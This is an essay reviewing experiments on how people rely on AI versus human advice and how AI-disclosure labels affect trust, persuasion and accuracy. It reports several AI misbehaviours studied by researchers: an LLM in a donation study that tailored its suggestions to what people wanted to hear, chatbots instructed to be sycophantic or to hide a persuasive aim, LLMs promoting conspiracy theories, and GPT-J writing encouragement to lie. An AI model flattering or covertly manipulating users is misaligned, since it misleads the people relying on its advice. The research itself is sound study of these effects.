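### ChatGPT, peers and professionals

Fu and Hanaki ran an experiment with 87 students at the University of Osaka in 2023 and 2024. The students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. Ten articles were written by humans, ten by GPT-2, an old language model, and ten were a mixture. The students then saw advice and answered again. For one group, the advice was an answer from ChatGPT (running GPT-4), and for the other it was another participant's first answer.

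The students gave ChatGPT more weight than their peers. It did them little good, because ChatGPT was hardly any better at the task. On a scale where 100% is perfect and answering "50" every time scores 60%, the advice from both sources scored about 72% on average, and the students' own first answers 71%. Their final answers scored about 73% in both groups. (The final answers of the ChatGPT group were significantly better, but by less than a percentage point on average.)

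This experiment compares two real advisors with true labels, unlike the experiments with identical numbers. The advisors' average quality was nearly the same, but their answers differed, so some of the difference in weight could come from how far each advisor's answers were from the students' own.

In an additional experiment, Fu and Hanaki included advice from linguists. Students relied on the linguists more than on their peers. They gave the linguists' advice less weight than ChatGPT's had received in the main experiment, but more than ChatGPT's received in the additional one. Fu and Hanaki attributed this to changing beliefs about how well AI can detect AI-written text. That is plausible, since by then people had often read about AI detectors accusing innocent students, but they did not test this explanation.

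Several recent studies concern investment, where many people face a real choice between a human and an AI advisor. Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports two experiments at City, University of London, with 138 and 578 participants. Participants first rated which kind of advisor they preferred, from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). They then played an investment game for money over 32 or 26 rounds. In each round, they chose an amount to invest, saw advice and chose again.

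In the first experiment, the average preference was 56.8, slightly on the human side. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no detectable difference between AI and human advice, and the second experiment repeated these results. Musso concludes that preferences barely matter for the use of advice, although people with strong preferences took more advice from the kind of advisor they preferred. The average person was only 7 points away from indifference, so the average weights would have been nearly equal even if individual preferences had mattered a good deal. For example, if each 10 points of preference for humans added 0.03 to the gap between the weights of human and AI advice, someone at 100 would give human advice 0.15 more weight, but the gap for the whole group would be 0.02, far too small to notice. The safer conclusion is that a mild average preference for humans doesn't produce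 a visible difference in reliance.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* had a more striking mismatch.

 

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people made investment decisions for real money after getting recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their advisor, most chose the professional, probably because they were unsure what an AI could do until they saw its recommendation. If so, preferences stated in advance reflect what people expect of AI advice in general, while reliance depends more on the advice they actually get.

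Advice can also come from a human and an AI together. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a European bank that compared pure AI investment advice with advice on which a human banker had the final say. Customers benefited from the banker's involvement. The researchers attribute most of that benefit to the emotional appeal a human gives the advice, which has little to do with its content. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* reports a similar effect with romantic partners. People generally preferred investment advice from their partner to advice from an AI, mainly because they felt that their partner cared about their financial well-being. They accepted their partner's advice about as readily whether or not the partner had used an AI. Giving the AI a name also narrowed the gap between the AI and the partner.

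If this is how people respond, a label such as "AI-generated, reviewed by your adviser" may raise reliance even when the review changes nothing.

### Why some studies find aversion and others appreciation

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm's estimate depends partly on whose estimate is the alternative. Logg and colleagues used the state-ranking task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but without showing anyone's past results, and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66% when it was their own. People were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but more confident in themselves (2.86) than in another participant (2.53). So part of what looks like aversion to algorithms is people's confidence in their own judgement,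 which would also lead them to discount advice from humans.

The kind of human advisor also matters. In most of the experiments that found appreciation, the human advisors were ordinary participants, and people have no reason to think highly of a random stranger's guess about an airport. Fu and Hanaki cite work by Larkin and colleagues in which people changed their medical and financial decisions more for a human expert than for an AI. People may take the word "algorithm" alone to mean a fairly good advisor, better than "another participant" and about as good as an "expert". The investment experiments in which people followed ChatGPT more than a professional don't fit this explanation neatly, but the two advisors' recommendations differed as well as their labels, and people were reacting to both.

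Then there is the way researchers measure reliance. Asking people to choose one forecaster exaggerates small differences in confidence, while the weight of advice does not. If two forecasters' errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the most accurate way to combine them is:

best weight on the advice = own squared error / (own squared error + advisor's squared error)

Suppose someone thinks the model's average squared error is 20% smaller than their own. The best weight on the model is then 1 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.56. If they see the model make a few mistakes and come to think its squared error is 20% larger than their own, the best weight drops to 1 / (1 + 1.2) = 0.45. Someone who can mix the two forecasts should change the weights only slightly, but someone who has to pick one should switch from the model's forecast to their own. The confidence ratings in the table above were similarly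 close, since people who had seen the model's results for the students were about equally confident in the model and in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues report that most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

Of the explanations, visible errors have the strongest evidence, because Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned who saw them and found the effect in two different tasks. But errors are not always easy to identify, since a sound investment can lose money. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, people's greater reliance on ChatGPT weakened when they saw interim investment results, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. Feedback therefore helps people judge an advisor only if good advice usually leads to good results while they are watching.

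The evidence on expertise is weaker than is often assumed. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, about Tesla's sales, sanctions for cyberattacks and Brexit. The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled human. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice carried the algorithm label. But the accuracy result rests on only three questions, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% probability to something that happened. The two groups also differed in many ways besides expertise. For instance, all but three of the professionals were men. The experiment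 suggests that experienced forecasters trust their own judgement over advice from any source, rather than distrusting algorithms in particular.

Experts may also object to particular uses of AI. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* combined two randomised experiments, a field study and interviews on investment decisions. The experts believed that AI could make good use of explicit knowledge, which people can write down, but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, which people have from experience and can't easily spell out. Whether they accepted the AI's advice depended on what it recommended.

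This is close to the usual explanation, which is that people accept algorithms for objective questions and resist them for subjective ones. Experiments by Castelo and colleagues, cited by Fu and Hanaki, support it, and the sarcasm task fits it. The dating experiment doesn't, since people gave an algorithm more weight than 48 other people when judging whether Julia would enjoy dinner with a particular man. But Julia was a stranger, and the 48 people knew no more about her than the algorithm did. Logg and colleagues mention studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's, and friends do know something an algorithm might not. Beliefs about who is better at the task explain all of these cases better than subjectivity does. In the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people were more likely to respond to advice if they thought its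 source was the better one for the task, though they reported these beliefs only after they had finished. Fu and Hanaki tested whether such beliefs differed when people were asked before or after the task, and they did not seem to.

The results may also differ because only some studies gave participants a stake in their decisions. The preference for a romantic partner's advice comes from imagined decisions. In *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, Verdickt (2024) also asked 3,600 Americans to imagine investing with AI, and their trust depended on who they were and what they already knew about AI. Most of the experiments in which people relied on AI at least as much as on humans paid them for good decisions. Payment can't fully explain the difference, though, because Dietvorst and colleagues also paid their participants, who still gave up money to avoid the model. The hypothetical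 studies also tend to ask about different advisors and decisions than the paid ones. An experiment could isolate the effect of payment by keeping the advice and labels the same and paying only half of the participants for accuracy.

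## How the label acts on advice and persuasion in words

The effect of an AI label on written advice depends on what researchers measure. The label lowers people's ratings of the advice and their stated willingness to follow it more clearly than it changes their paid decisions or opinions. But some of the experiments on decisions could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on ratings. The label might matter less for an argument than for a numerical estimate, because written advice usually includes reasons that people can weigh without knowing who wrote them. When the advice is a number, people have little to judge it by except its source and its distance from their own estimate.

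### Ratings and intentions

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people four short online exchanges in which a patient asks about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and gets an answer. One group read that a physician had written the answers, another that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a physician had worked with AI. All three groups saw the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had checked and extended, so only the third label was true.

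In the first of two studies, the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's reliability by 0.28 standard deviations and of its empathy by 0.27, but did not change how easy people found the answers to understand. The second study, which used a sample representative of the UK population, replicated these results and also measured willingness to follow the advice, which was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower when the label mentioned AI.

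Advice credited to both a physician and AI got about the same reliability and empathy ratings as advice credited to AI alone. In the field experiment at a European bank, by contrast, customers benefited when a banker had the final say on the AI's advice. Perhaps people see a banker who checks an AI as improving the advice, but think less of a doctor who uses one. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) fits this reading. Its 1,276 participants rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned any use of AI, even for administrative work, and they were less willing to make an appointment.

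Reis and colleagues also measured one behaviour. At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Among those who had read about a physician, 19.3% saved the link, as did 18.5% of those who had read about an AI and 22.9% of those who had read about both. These shares did not differ significantly.

With 410 people in each group, the margin of error on the 0.8-point gap between physician and AI is about 5.4 points. If the label had shifted link-saving as much as it shifted willingness, the share would have fallen from 19% to about 12%, a drop just outside that margin. So the label probably affected this choice less than it affected the ratings. But saving a link shows curiosity, and people can be curious about a medical chatbot without intending to follow its advice.

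Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4 answer the same dilemmas in Appiah's style. They then divided 642 people into three groups:

| Group | What participants saw | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
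| Source shown | Both answers with true labels | 46.8% |
| Source hidden | Both answers without labels | 53.7% |

The 27.4% and 46.8% figures come from different questions. The first group said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI, while the other two said which of two answers was more useful. A person can prefer to consult a philosopher and still think that the AI wrote the better answer in a particular case. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of question, rather than seeing the AI's advice, may explain part of the increase. The effect of the labels is the difference between the last two groups, about 7 percentage points.

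Participants in those two groups also rated each answer's usefulness from 1 to 7. The published regression implies these averages:

| | Source shown | Source hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 4.90 | 5.05 |
| Appiah's answers | 5.18 | 4.94 |

Showing the source lowered the AI's rating by 0.15 points and raised Appiah's by 0.24. More than half of what Meincke and colleagues call algorithm aversion therefore comes from the human expert's higher rating. A chatbot labelled as an AI does not usually appear beside a labelled expert, so these figures suggest that disclosure would lower its rating by only 0.15 points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

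Professionals also seem to favor advice they attribute to experts. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians could not tell AI-written psychological advice from expert advice, but they gave better ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, so the clinicians may have credited experts with the answers they already liked.

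People's intentions about their own lives may be harder to shift than their ratings of advice to a stranger. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to be sycophantic by treating whatever the person had done as reasonable. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI changed neither people's ratings of it nor their views of the conflict. Banners that also warned that it might agree with people when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but these banners did not significantly change how right people thought they were or whether they intended to make amends.

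The result for the plain AI banner is fairly solid, since the data rule out all but small effects on the two outcomes about the conflict. The contrast in the title is less certain, because the warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as the smaller drops in trust, and the true effect could be as large as 0.2. The warnings may have weakened the chatbot's influence by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

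### Decisions with money at stake

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested advice that tempts people to lie. Their 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each point reported was worth £0.50, up to £3 for a 6. The researchers paid one participant in ten. They could not check any single report, but honest reports would average 3.5.

Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. People wrote some of these texts, and the rest came from GPT-J, a small open LLM that the researchers had trained on the human texts. Some participants learned whether a person or GPT-J had written their advice, while the others read that there was a 50% chance of each.

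People who got no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some of them were already lying. AI-written encouragement to lie raised the average to 4.59 when people were unsure of the source and to 4.61 when they knew an AI had written it. Human-written encouragement had about the same effect when people were unsure of the source (4.58). Advice to be honest had no effect, with averages of 4.00 for the AI's texts and 3.92 for the human ones.

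Leib and colleagues conclude that disclosure does not protect people from corrupting advice. Nothing in their data suggests that it does, but the test was weaker than it appears because the comparison group knew that the author might be an AI. The experiment therefore compared people who were sure who wrote the advice with people who were half sure. If a label's effect grows in proportion to people's certainty, this design would measure only half of the difference between knowing that the advisor is an AI and believing that it is human.

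If this full difference were 0.28 standard deviations, as it was for reliability in the first medical study, it would be about 0.39 points on the die reports, and the experiment would show about 0.19 points of it. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of disclosure runs from a drop of 0.24 points to a rise of 0.29, so it includes a drop of 0.19. The participants who knew their source for certain provide better evidence, because they too responded about equally to advice from an AI and from a human.

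The likely reason is that people who are tempted to lie are looking for an excuse, and advice from an AI can serve as one just as well as advice from a person. On scales from 0 to 100, participants who knew the source of their advice rated lying as more justifiable after encouragement to lie (41) than after encouragement to be honest (28), and as more common (76 versus 67). Neither effect differed detectably between AI and human authors. People also assigned about as much responsibility for their report to an AI advisor (28) as to a human one (27). If this explanation is right, the result may not apply to advice that people would lose something by following, because they would then have a motive to find fault with the source.

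In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated openly labelled LLM advisors far above human ones, but gave similar amounts of a possible £97 prize to charity after talking to either (£25.8 and £28.3). A third group with no advisor gave £30.4, not significantly more than either of the other groups.

The chat records suggest that an advisor can earn a high rating by approving of people's plans, without changing their decisions. Participants in the two advice groups named a provisional amount before the chat, and this amount largely predicted what they finally gave. The LLM endorsed people's plans in 87% of conversations and the human advisors in 47%, and both almost never disagreed openly. When queried outside the conversations, the same LLM gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tests, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37, apparently because it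 adjusted its advice to what they wanted to hear.

Participants said that the LLM had changed their minds slightly more than the human advisors had, which is another reason not to rely on what people say about advice. But the LLM's advice may still have affected donations. The published test implies that people who talked to the LLM could have given anything from about £10 less to £1 more than people with no advisor, and £10 would be a third of the average donation.

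### Opinions on policy

Opinions are a useful middle case because researchers can measure them before and after a message without anyone having to act. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told the author was an expert AI model, some were told it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing.

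The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI label, support rose 1.0 point less than with the human label and 0.1 points more than with no label. Neither difference was significant. The confidence interval for the difference between the AI and human labels runs from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more, so an AI label could reduce a message's effect by up to about 30% compared with a human label, or not reduce it.

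Inattention and disbelief do not explain this result, because about 95% of the people with the AI label and 89% of those with the human label believed it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded the people who did not, the gap between the two labels grew to 1.8 points (p = .063), though excluding doubters can itself create a gap. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people held firm views, to give the messages and the labels the best chance of making a difference.

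The findings are limited because both labels claimed expertise. "Expert AI model" is more flattering than most disclosure rules would require, and a plain "AI-generated" might be less persuasive. The unlabelled messages used for comparison also left readers unsure about who wrote them. Of the people who saw no label, 31% thought that an AI had written the message and 39% thought that a human had.

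In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a plain label in live conversation. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same banner and a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its aim.

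Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by only 6.3 when people had also read the instructions. Those who read the instructions argued back more in their minds, rated the conversation as more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, but they were not clearly angrier.

The plain label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said so afterwards. The experiment shows that labelling an obvious chatbot achieves very little, but it can't show what would happen if people who mistook a chatbot for a human learned the truth, because it included hardly any such people. Many participants did not know the chatbot's purpose, however, and learning it halved the effect. The card revealed the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim all at once,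 so we can't tell which mattered most.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Two experiments labelled the AI as human in conversation and reached different conclusions. Both built on earlier work in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed, debated it with an LLM and became less sure of it. Some researchers suspected that the debates worked because people see a machine as neutral or find it less embarrassing to admit a mistake to one. If so, a human label should weaken the effect.

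In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people debate either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief for two rounds, and participants were told that they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". Their confidence in the belief, rated from 0 to 100, fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two labels.

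Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar experiment on conspiracy theories about Covid-19, with participants who had negative views of the vaccines. Confidence in the theories fell by 7.1 points after three rounds with an openly labelled AI, and by about 12.9 points when people thought they were talking to a human. It rose by 0.8 points among people who chatted with the AI about an unrelated subject. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better than the human one.

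| | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Any conspiracy theory, or another belief that experts reject | Conspiracy theories about Covid-19 |
| Human label | An "expert", human only by implication | A communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training |
| People who doubted the human label | Kept in the main analysis | Excluded (87 people) |
| Extra effect of the human label | None detected | 5.9 points (95% CI 2.6 to 9.2) |

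The two experiments' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, an openly labelled AI reduced the beliefs, and labelling the AI as human did not weaken the effect. This is evidence against the theory that these debates work because people trust a machine to be neutral. In the Covid-19 experiment, participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves.

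They disagree about whether a human label adds anything, and part of that disagreement comes from who was left in the analysis. The group sizes in the Covid-19 experiment imply that the 87 doubters were about a third of the people who got the human label. Suppose that they had stayed in and had changed their minds as much as people with the AI label did. The average fall under the human label would then be:

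(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 7.1) / 269 ≈ 11.0 points

This cuts the advantage of the human label from 5.9 points to about 4. If the doubters had not changed their minds at all, perhaps because they resented the deception, the advantage would be only 1.7 points. Ballot and colleagues found that the doubters resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but note that the people who remained may have been the most gullible.

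Boissin and colleagues could have missed an effect of this size. The margin of error was about 2.4 points for their comparison between the two kinds of belief, and would be roughly 3.3 points for a comparison of the labels among the 506 conspiracy believers alone. So they could easily have missed a difference of 2 points and might have missed one of 4. The word "expert" also left people unsure whether their partner was human. In their closing comments, 45% of those with this label wrote as if they had talked to a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell.

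Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the data. Here, the model that predicted the data less well had six extra terms, for the label, the style of writing and all their combinations with each other and with the kind of belief. The figure is evidence against adding all six terms together, so it is much weaker evidence about the label alone.

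Ballot and colleagues favour another explanation, that people care more about the source when a subject affects them personally, as health does. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* gives this some independent support. It summarises a meta-analysis of 163 studies in which people resisted AI when a task, such as a medical decision, seemed to call for personal treatment, even if the AI performed better. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people had become warier of chatbots by the time of the later experiment.

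The effect of a human label may also depend on the kind of human it describes. Someone who believes that the authorities lied about Covid-19 has little reason to trust an "expert", but may see a student or a trainee social worker as harmless. Ballot and colleagues raise a version of this possibility, since a large part of the human label's advantage was statistically linked to how neutral the partner seemed.

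### Bystanders and decision-makers

In their meta-analysis *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, published in the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing* special issue on generative AI, Jin, Yang and colleagues found that decision-makers, who choose whether to accept advice, generally prefer it from humans, while bystanders, who judge advice without acting on it, show no significant preference. The preference weakens when a decision feels remote or has little personal relevance. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* gives the example of health plans. People are more likely to adopt a plan if a human recommends it, but when they don't have to act, they rate plans recommended by an AI just as highly.

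The label experiments mostly show the opposite. Participants in the medical study by Reis and colleagues were bystanders judging answers to other people's questions, and they rated AI-labelled advice lower. The readers of "The Ethicist" were also bystanders, and the labels shifted their judgements towards the human. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, had 1,502 Americans judge health advice to fictional patients, and the participants found it more credible from a nurse than from ChatGPT or a specialised "AI nurse". The people who reported die rolls, by contrast, were making their own decisions for money, and the source of their advice made no detectable difference.

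The two sets of results are compatible if bystanders in the meta-analysis mostly compared texts that humans and AIs had actually written. Better writing by the AI could then make up for the penalty from its label, as it did in the relationship-advice experiment by Festor and colleagues. A label experiment holds the text constant, so only the penalty remains. The content of advice can also outweigh its label. Landrum and colleagues found that advice that went against common sense, such as recommending full-fat dairy to someone with high cholesterol, lost at least as much credibility as advice from an AI.

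If saying that one would accept a recommendation counts as a decision, then the medical study's willingness question measures a decision, and its results are consistent with the meta-analysis: the label affected willingness somewhat more than it affected the ratings. The label may affect real decisions for small sums differently, either because people behave differently when money is at stake or because a £3 bonus is too small for them to care who advised them.

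*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effects from about 76,000 people, puts the average resistance to AI at 0.21 standard deviations and argues that this resistance often results from how researchers study it. This average is close to the penalties in the medical ratings. The American Marketing Association draws on the work of Jin and colleagues to recommend human advisers for sensitive health decisions. Evidence from patients choosing their own treatment would support that recommendation better, but none of the label experiments described here observed such a choice.

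## Whether disclosure helps people tell good advice from bad

The label "AI-generated" is the same on an AI's right answers and its wrong ones, so people can't use it to tell them apart. It could help indirectly by prompting people to check advice they would otherwise have accepted. But it could also just make them follow less of both the good and the bad advice, and whether that helps them depends on how good the advisor is.

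Take questions with two possible answers on which a person and an advisor disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. The person's final accuracy on these questions is:

accuracy = (share advisor gets right) × (rate of following right advice) + (share advisor gets wrong) × (1 − rate of following wrong advice)

Suppose a person answers questions that each have two possible answers, with an advisor that is right on 80% of them. If the person follows the advice 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, they answer 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the questions correctly. If labeling the advisor as an AI reduces how often they follow it to 50%, their accuracy falls to 50%. With an advisor that is right only 40% of the time, the same reduction raises their accuracy from 46% to 50%.

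| | Advisor right 80% of the time | Advisor right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follows 70% of all advice | 62% | 46% |
| Follows 50% of all advice | 50% | 50% |
| Follows 75% of right advice, 30% of wrong advice | 74% | 72% |

In the bottom row, the person follows about as much of the better advisor's advice as in the top row (66% against 70%), but accuracy is 12 points higher because most of the advice the person rejects is wrong. The advisor's quality also matters much less than in the top row.

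A label that makes people more cautious will usually lead them to reject some right advice. The better advisor gives four right answers for every wrong one, so a one-percentage-point drop in how often people follow its right advice cancels out the benefit of a four-point drop in how often they follow its wrong advice. With an advisor that is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 19 to 1. General caution therefore becomes less worthwhile as AI advice improves, at least where both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. But a doctor might reasonably accept several missed improvements to avoid one dangerous error.

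Most experiments on labels used advice of only one quality or never scored it as right or wrong, so they can't show which row of the table their participants were in.

### Labels on right and wrong advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment that varied both the stated source of the advice and whether it was correct. In the experiment, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine viewed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were correct and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of them, but some participants read that they came from an AI system and the others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

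The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses or those of the other physicians. Radiologists' diagnoses were about 40% more accurate after correct advice than after wrong advice, and the other physicians' were about 38% more accurate. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed every case in which they got wrong advice.

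Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable label effect. Its confidence intervals are wide enough that the odds of a correct diagnosis could be about twice as high under one label as under the other. The physicians also saw the advice together with the X-ray, so some of the wrong diagnoses may have been mistakes they would have made anyway. But *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes other work, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong AI suggestions impaired radiologists at every level of experience.

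An experiment on health posts found that an AI label made people's judgement worse. The 433 participants rated the credibility of eight posts on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had written all eight in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo; four were accurate and four were based on known rumours about food or disease. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that its content had been detected as AI-generated.

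The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts. The published coefficients seem to imply that the rise was about 0.7 points, which would shrink the gap between true and false posts by 0.9. The researchers had expected the opposite in both cases. They suggest that false claims sound factual because people think of AI as objective, while true explanations lose the authority of a human expert. That is possible, but it is not obvious why readers would apply the first idea to false posts and the second to true ones.

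A simpler explanation is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that people in a pretest found credible (above 3.5) and false posts that they did not (between 1.5 and 2.5). Uncertain readers would move both ratings towards the middle of the scale, which would look like a crossover. This doesn't readily explain why ratings of the false posts moved so much further than those of the true ones, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

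People with more negative attitudes to AI lowered their ratings of true posts more when the posts carried an AI label. For posts about food, the label also raised their ratings of false posts, though by less than it raised other people's. So distrust of AI led these readers to discount accurate information without fully protecting them from rumours. These findings are based on ratings of eight short posts, which nobody had to act on.

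Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, tested errors of reasoning, which readers can find in the text without knowing any facts. Their 505 American participants rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. One such comment argued that people should go on fearing snakes because they always have. Each participant saw one label throughout, or none:

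| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments had an average rating of 3.84, with no clear difference between the labels. Readers therefore rated sound comments higher than fallacious ones by about 1.3 points with the AI label, 1.4 with no label, and only 0.5 with the human label.

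The AI label made readers much better at spotting bad arguments than a human label did, but it made no detectable difference compared with no label. Telling people that a human was responsible made them worse at spotting bad arguments, perhaps because they then read less carefully. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first took about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the others, and were just as confident in their ratings.

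The label "human with AI assistance" was true of every comment, yet readers were worse at spotting fallacies with it than with no label. When Nahar and colleagues asked what the label meant, participants took it to describe human ideas that an AI had polished. A company that wanted to disclose its use of AI while losing as little credibility as possible would presumably choose this wording.

These effects are far larger than most label effects on ratings, so they need replication before anyone relies on their exact size. Participants had also just read an introduction to fallacies and knew to look for them, unlike most people reading comments online. When Nahar and colleagues gave LLMs the same task, the labels had hardly any effect, but the LLMs were not better judges overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash separated sound from fallacious comments by 1.24 points, the widest gap of the three models tested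 but narrower than the gap for human readers with no label.

The Weibo posts and the news comments differ in language, country and kind of error. A protective label should make bad content less credible than it is without a label, but an AI label did not do this in either experiment.

### True labels and false ones

The experiment behind *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* and *Trustworthy FinAInce* varied the accuracy of the label but not of the advice. Its 285 participants read advice on eight money decisions, such as paying off a credit card. For each decision, the AI-style, expert-style and community-style versions made the same recommendation with the same figures. Because none of the advice was bad, the experiment can show whether true labels help people see differences between advisors, but not whether people reject bad advice.

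Labels added little. People who saw no label already rated the expert-style advice above the AI-style advice on eight of ten measures, including how clearly it reasoned and how far they would rely on it. Correct labels significantly affected only how well the advice seemed to fit the situation. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, an AI label did not significantly change ratings of the message, its safety, its handling of risk or the source's knowledge compared with no label. An expert label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations.

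False labels raised ratings of AI-style advice by 0.42 standard deviations for both fit and overall quality. Correct labels raised ratings of fit by almost as much (0.40), but had no significant effect on ratings of overall quality. The researchers conclude that disclosure is useful only if it is accurate, and warn that a false label may lead people to base their trust on the wrong source. The warning is sensible, but the evidence that true and false labels have different effects is mixed.

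The researchers also found that people distinguished the styles most clearly when the advice was labeled as AI, and they suggest that the label makes people examine advice more closely. If so, disclosure would indirectly help people tell good advice from bad. But the researchers say this descriptive analysis should not count as confirmation, and the results for news comments don't support the explanation, since readers there did no better with an AI label than with none.

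Examining an AI's advice more closely may not be enough to tell whether it is good when the AI argues well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for or against it. The LLMs could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective. People who had talked to a misleading LLM rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who had talked to a debunking one.

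Participants showed some signs of telling good advice from bad. Debunking produced more of the large changes in belief than the misleading conversations did. Debunking also improved the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards a good deal, while the misleading conversations had little effect on them. But the most effective protection was instructing the model to give only accurate information, which made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

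### Revealing how accurate the advisor is

An advisor's track record is a more obvious thing to disclose than its identity if the aim is to help people decide how far to follow its advice. Disclosing the record could also let people judge the advisor without waiting for feedback.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts from a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. The researchers selected the AI's guesses so that one, two or three of the five were right. Everyone knew the advisor was an AI, but only half learned how many of its guesses were right.

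| AI's accuracy | Switched to its guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When the AI's accuracy was hidden, people switched to a very bad advisor's advice almost as often as to a fairly good one's. When they knew the accuracy, they followed the two weaker advisors less often and the best one about as often as before. An identity label couldn't have had this effect, because all three advisors would have had the same label.

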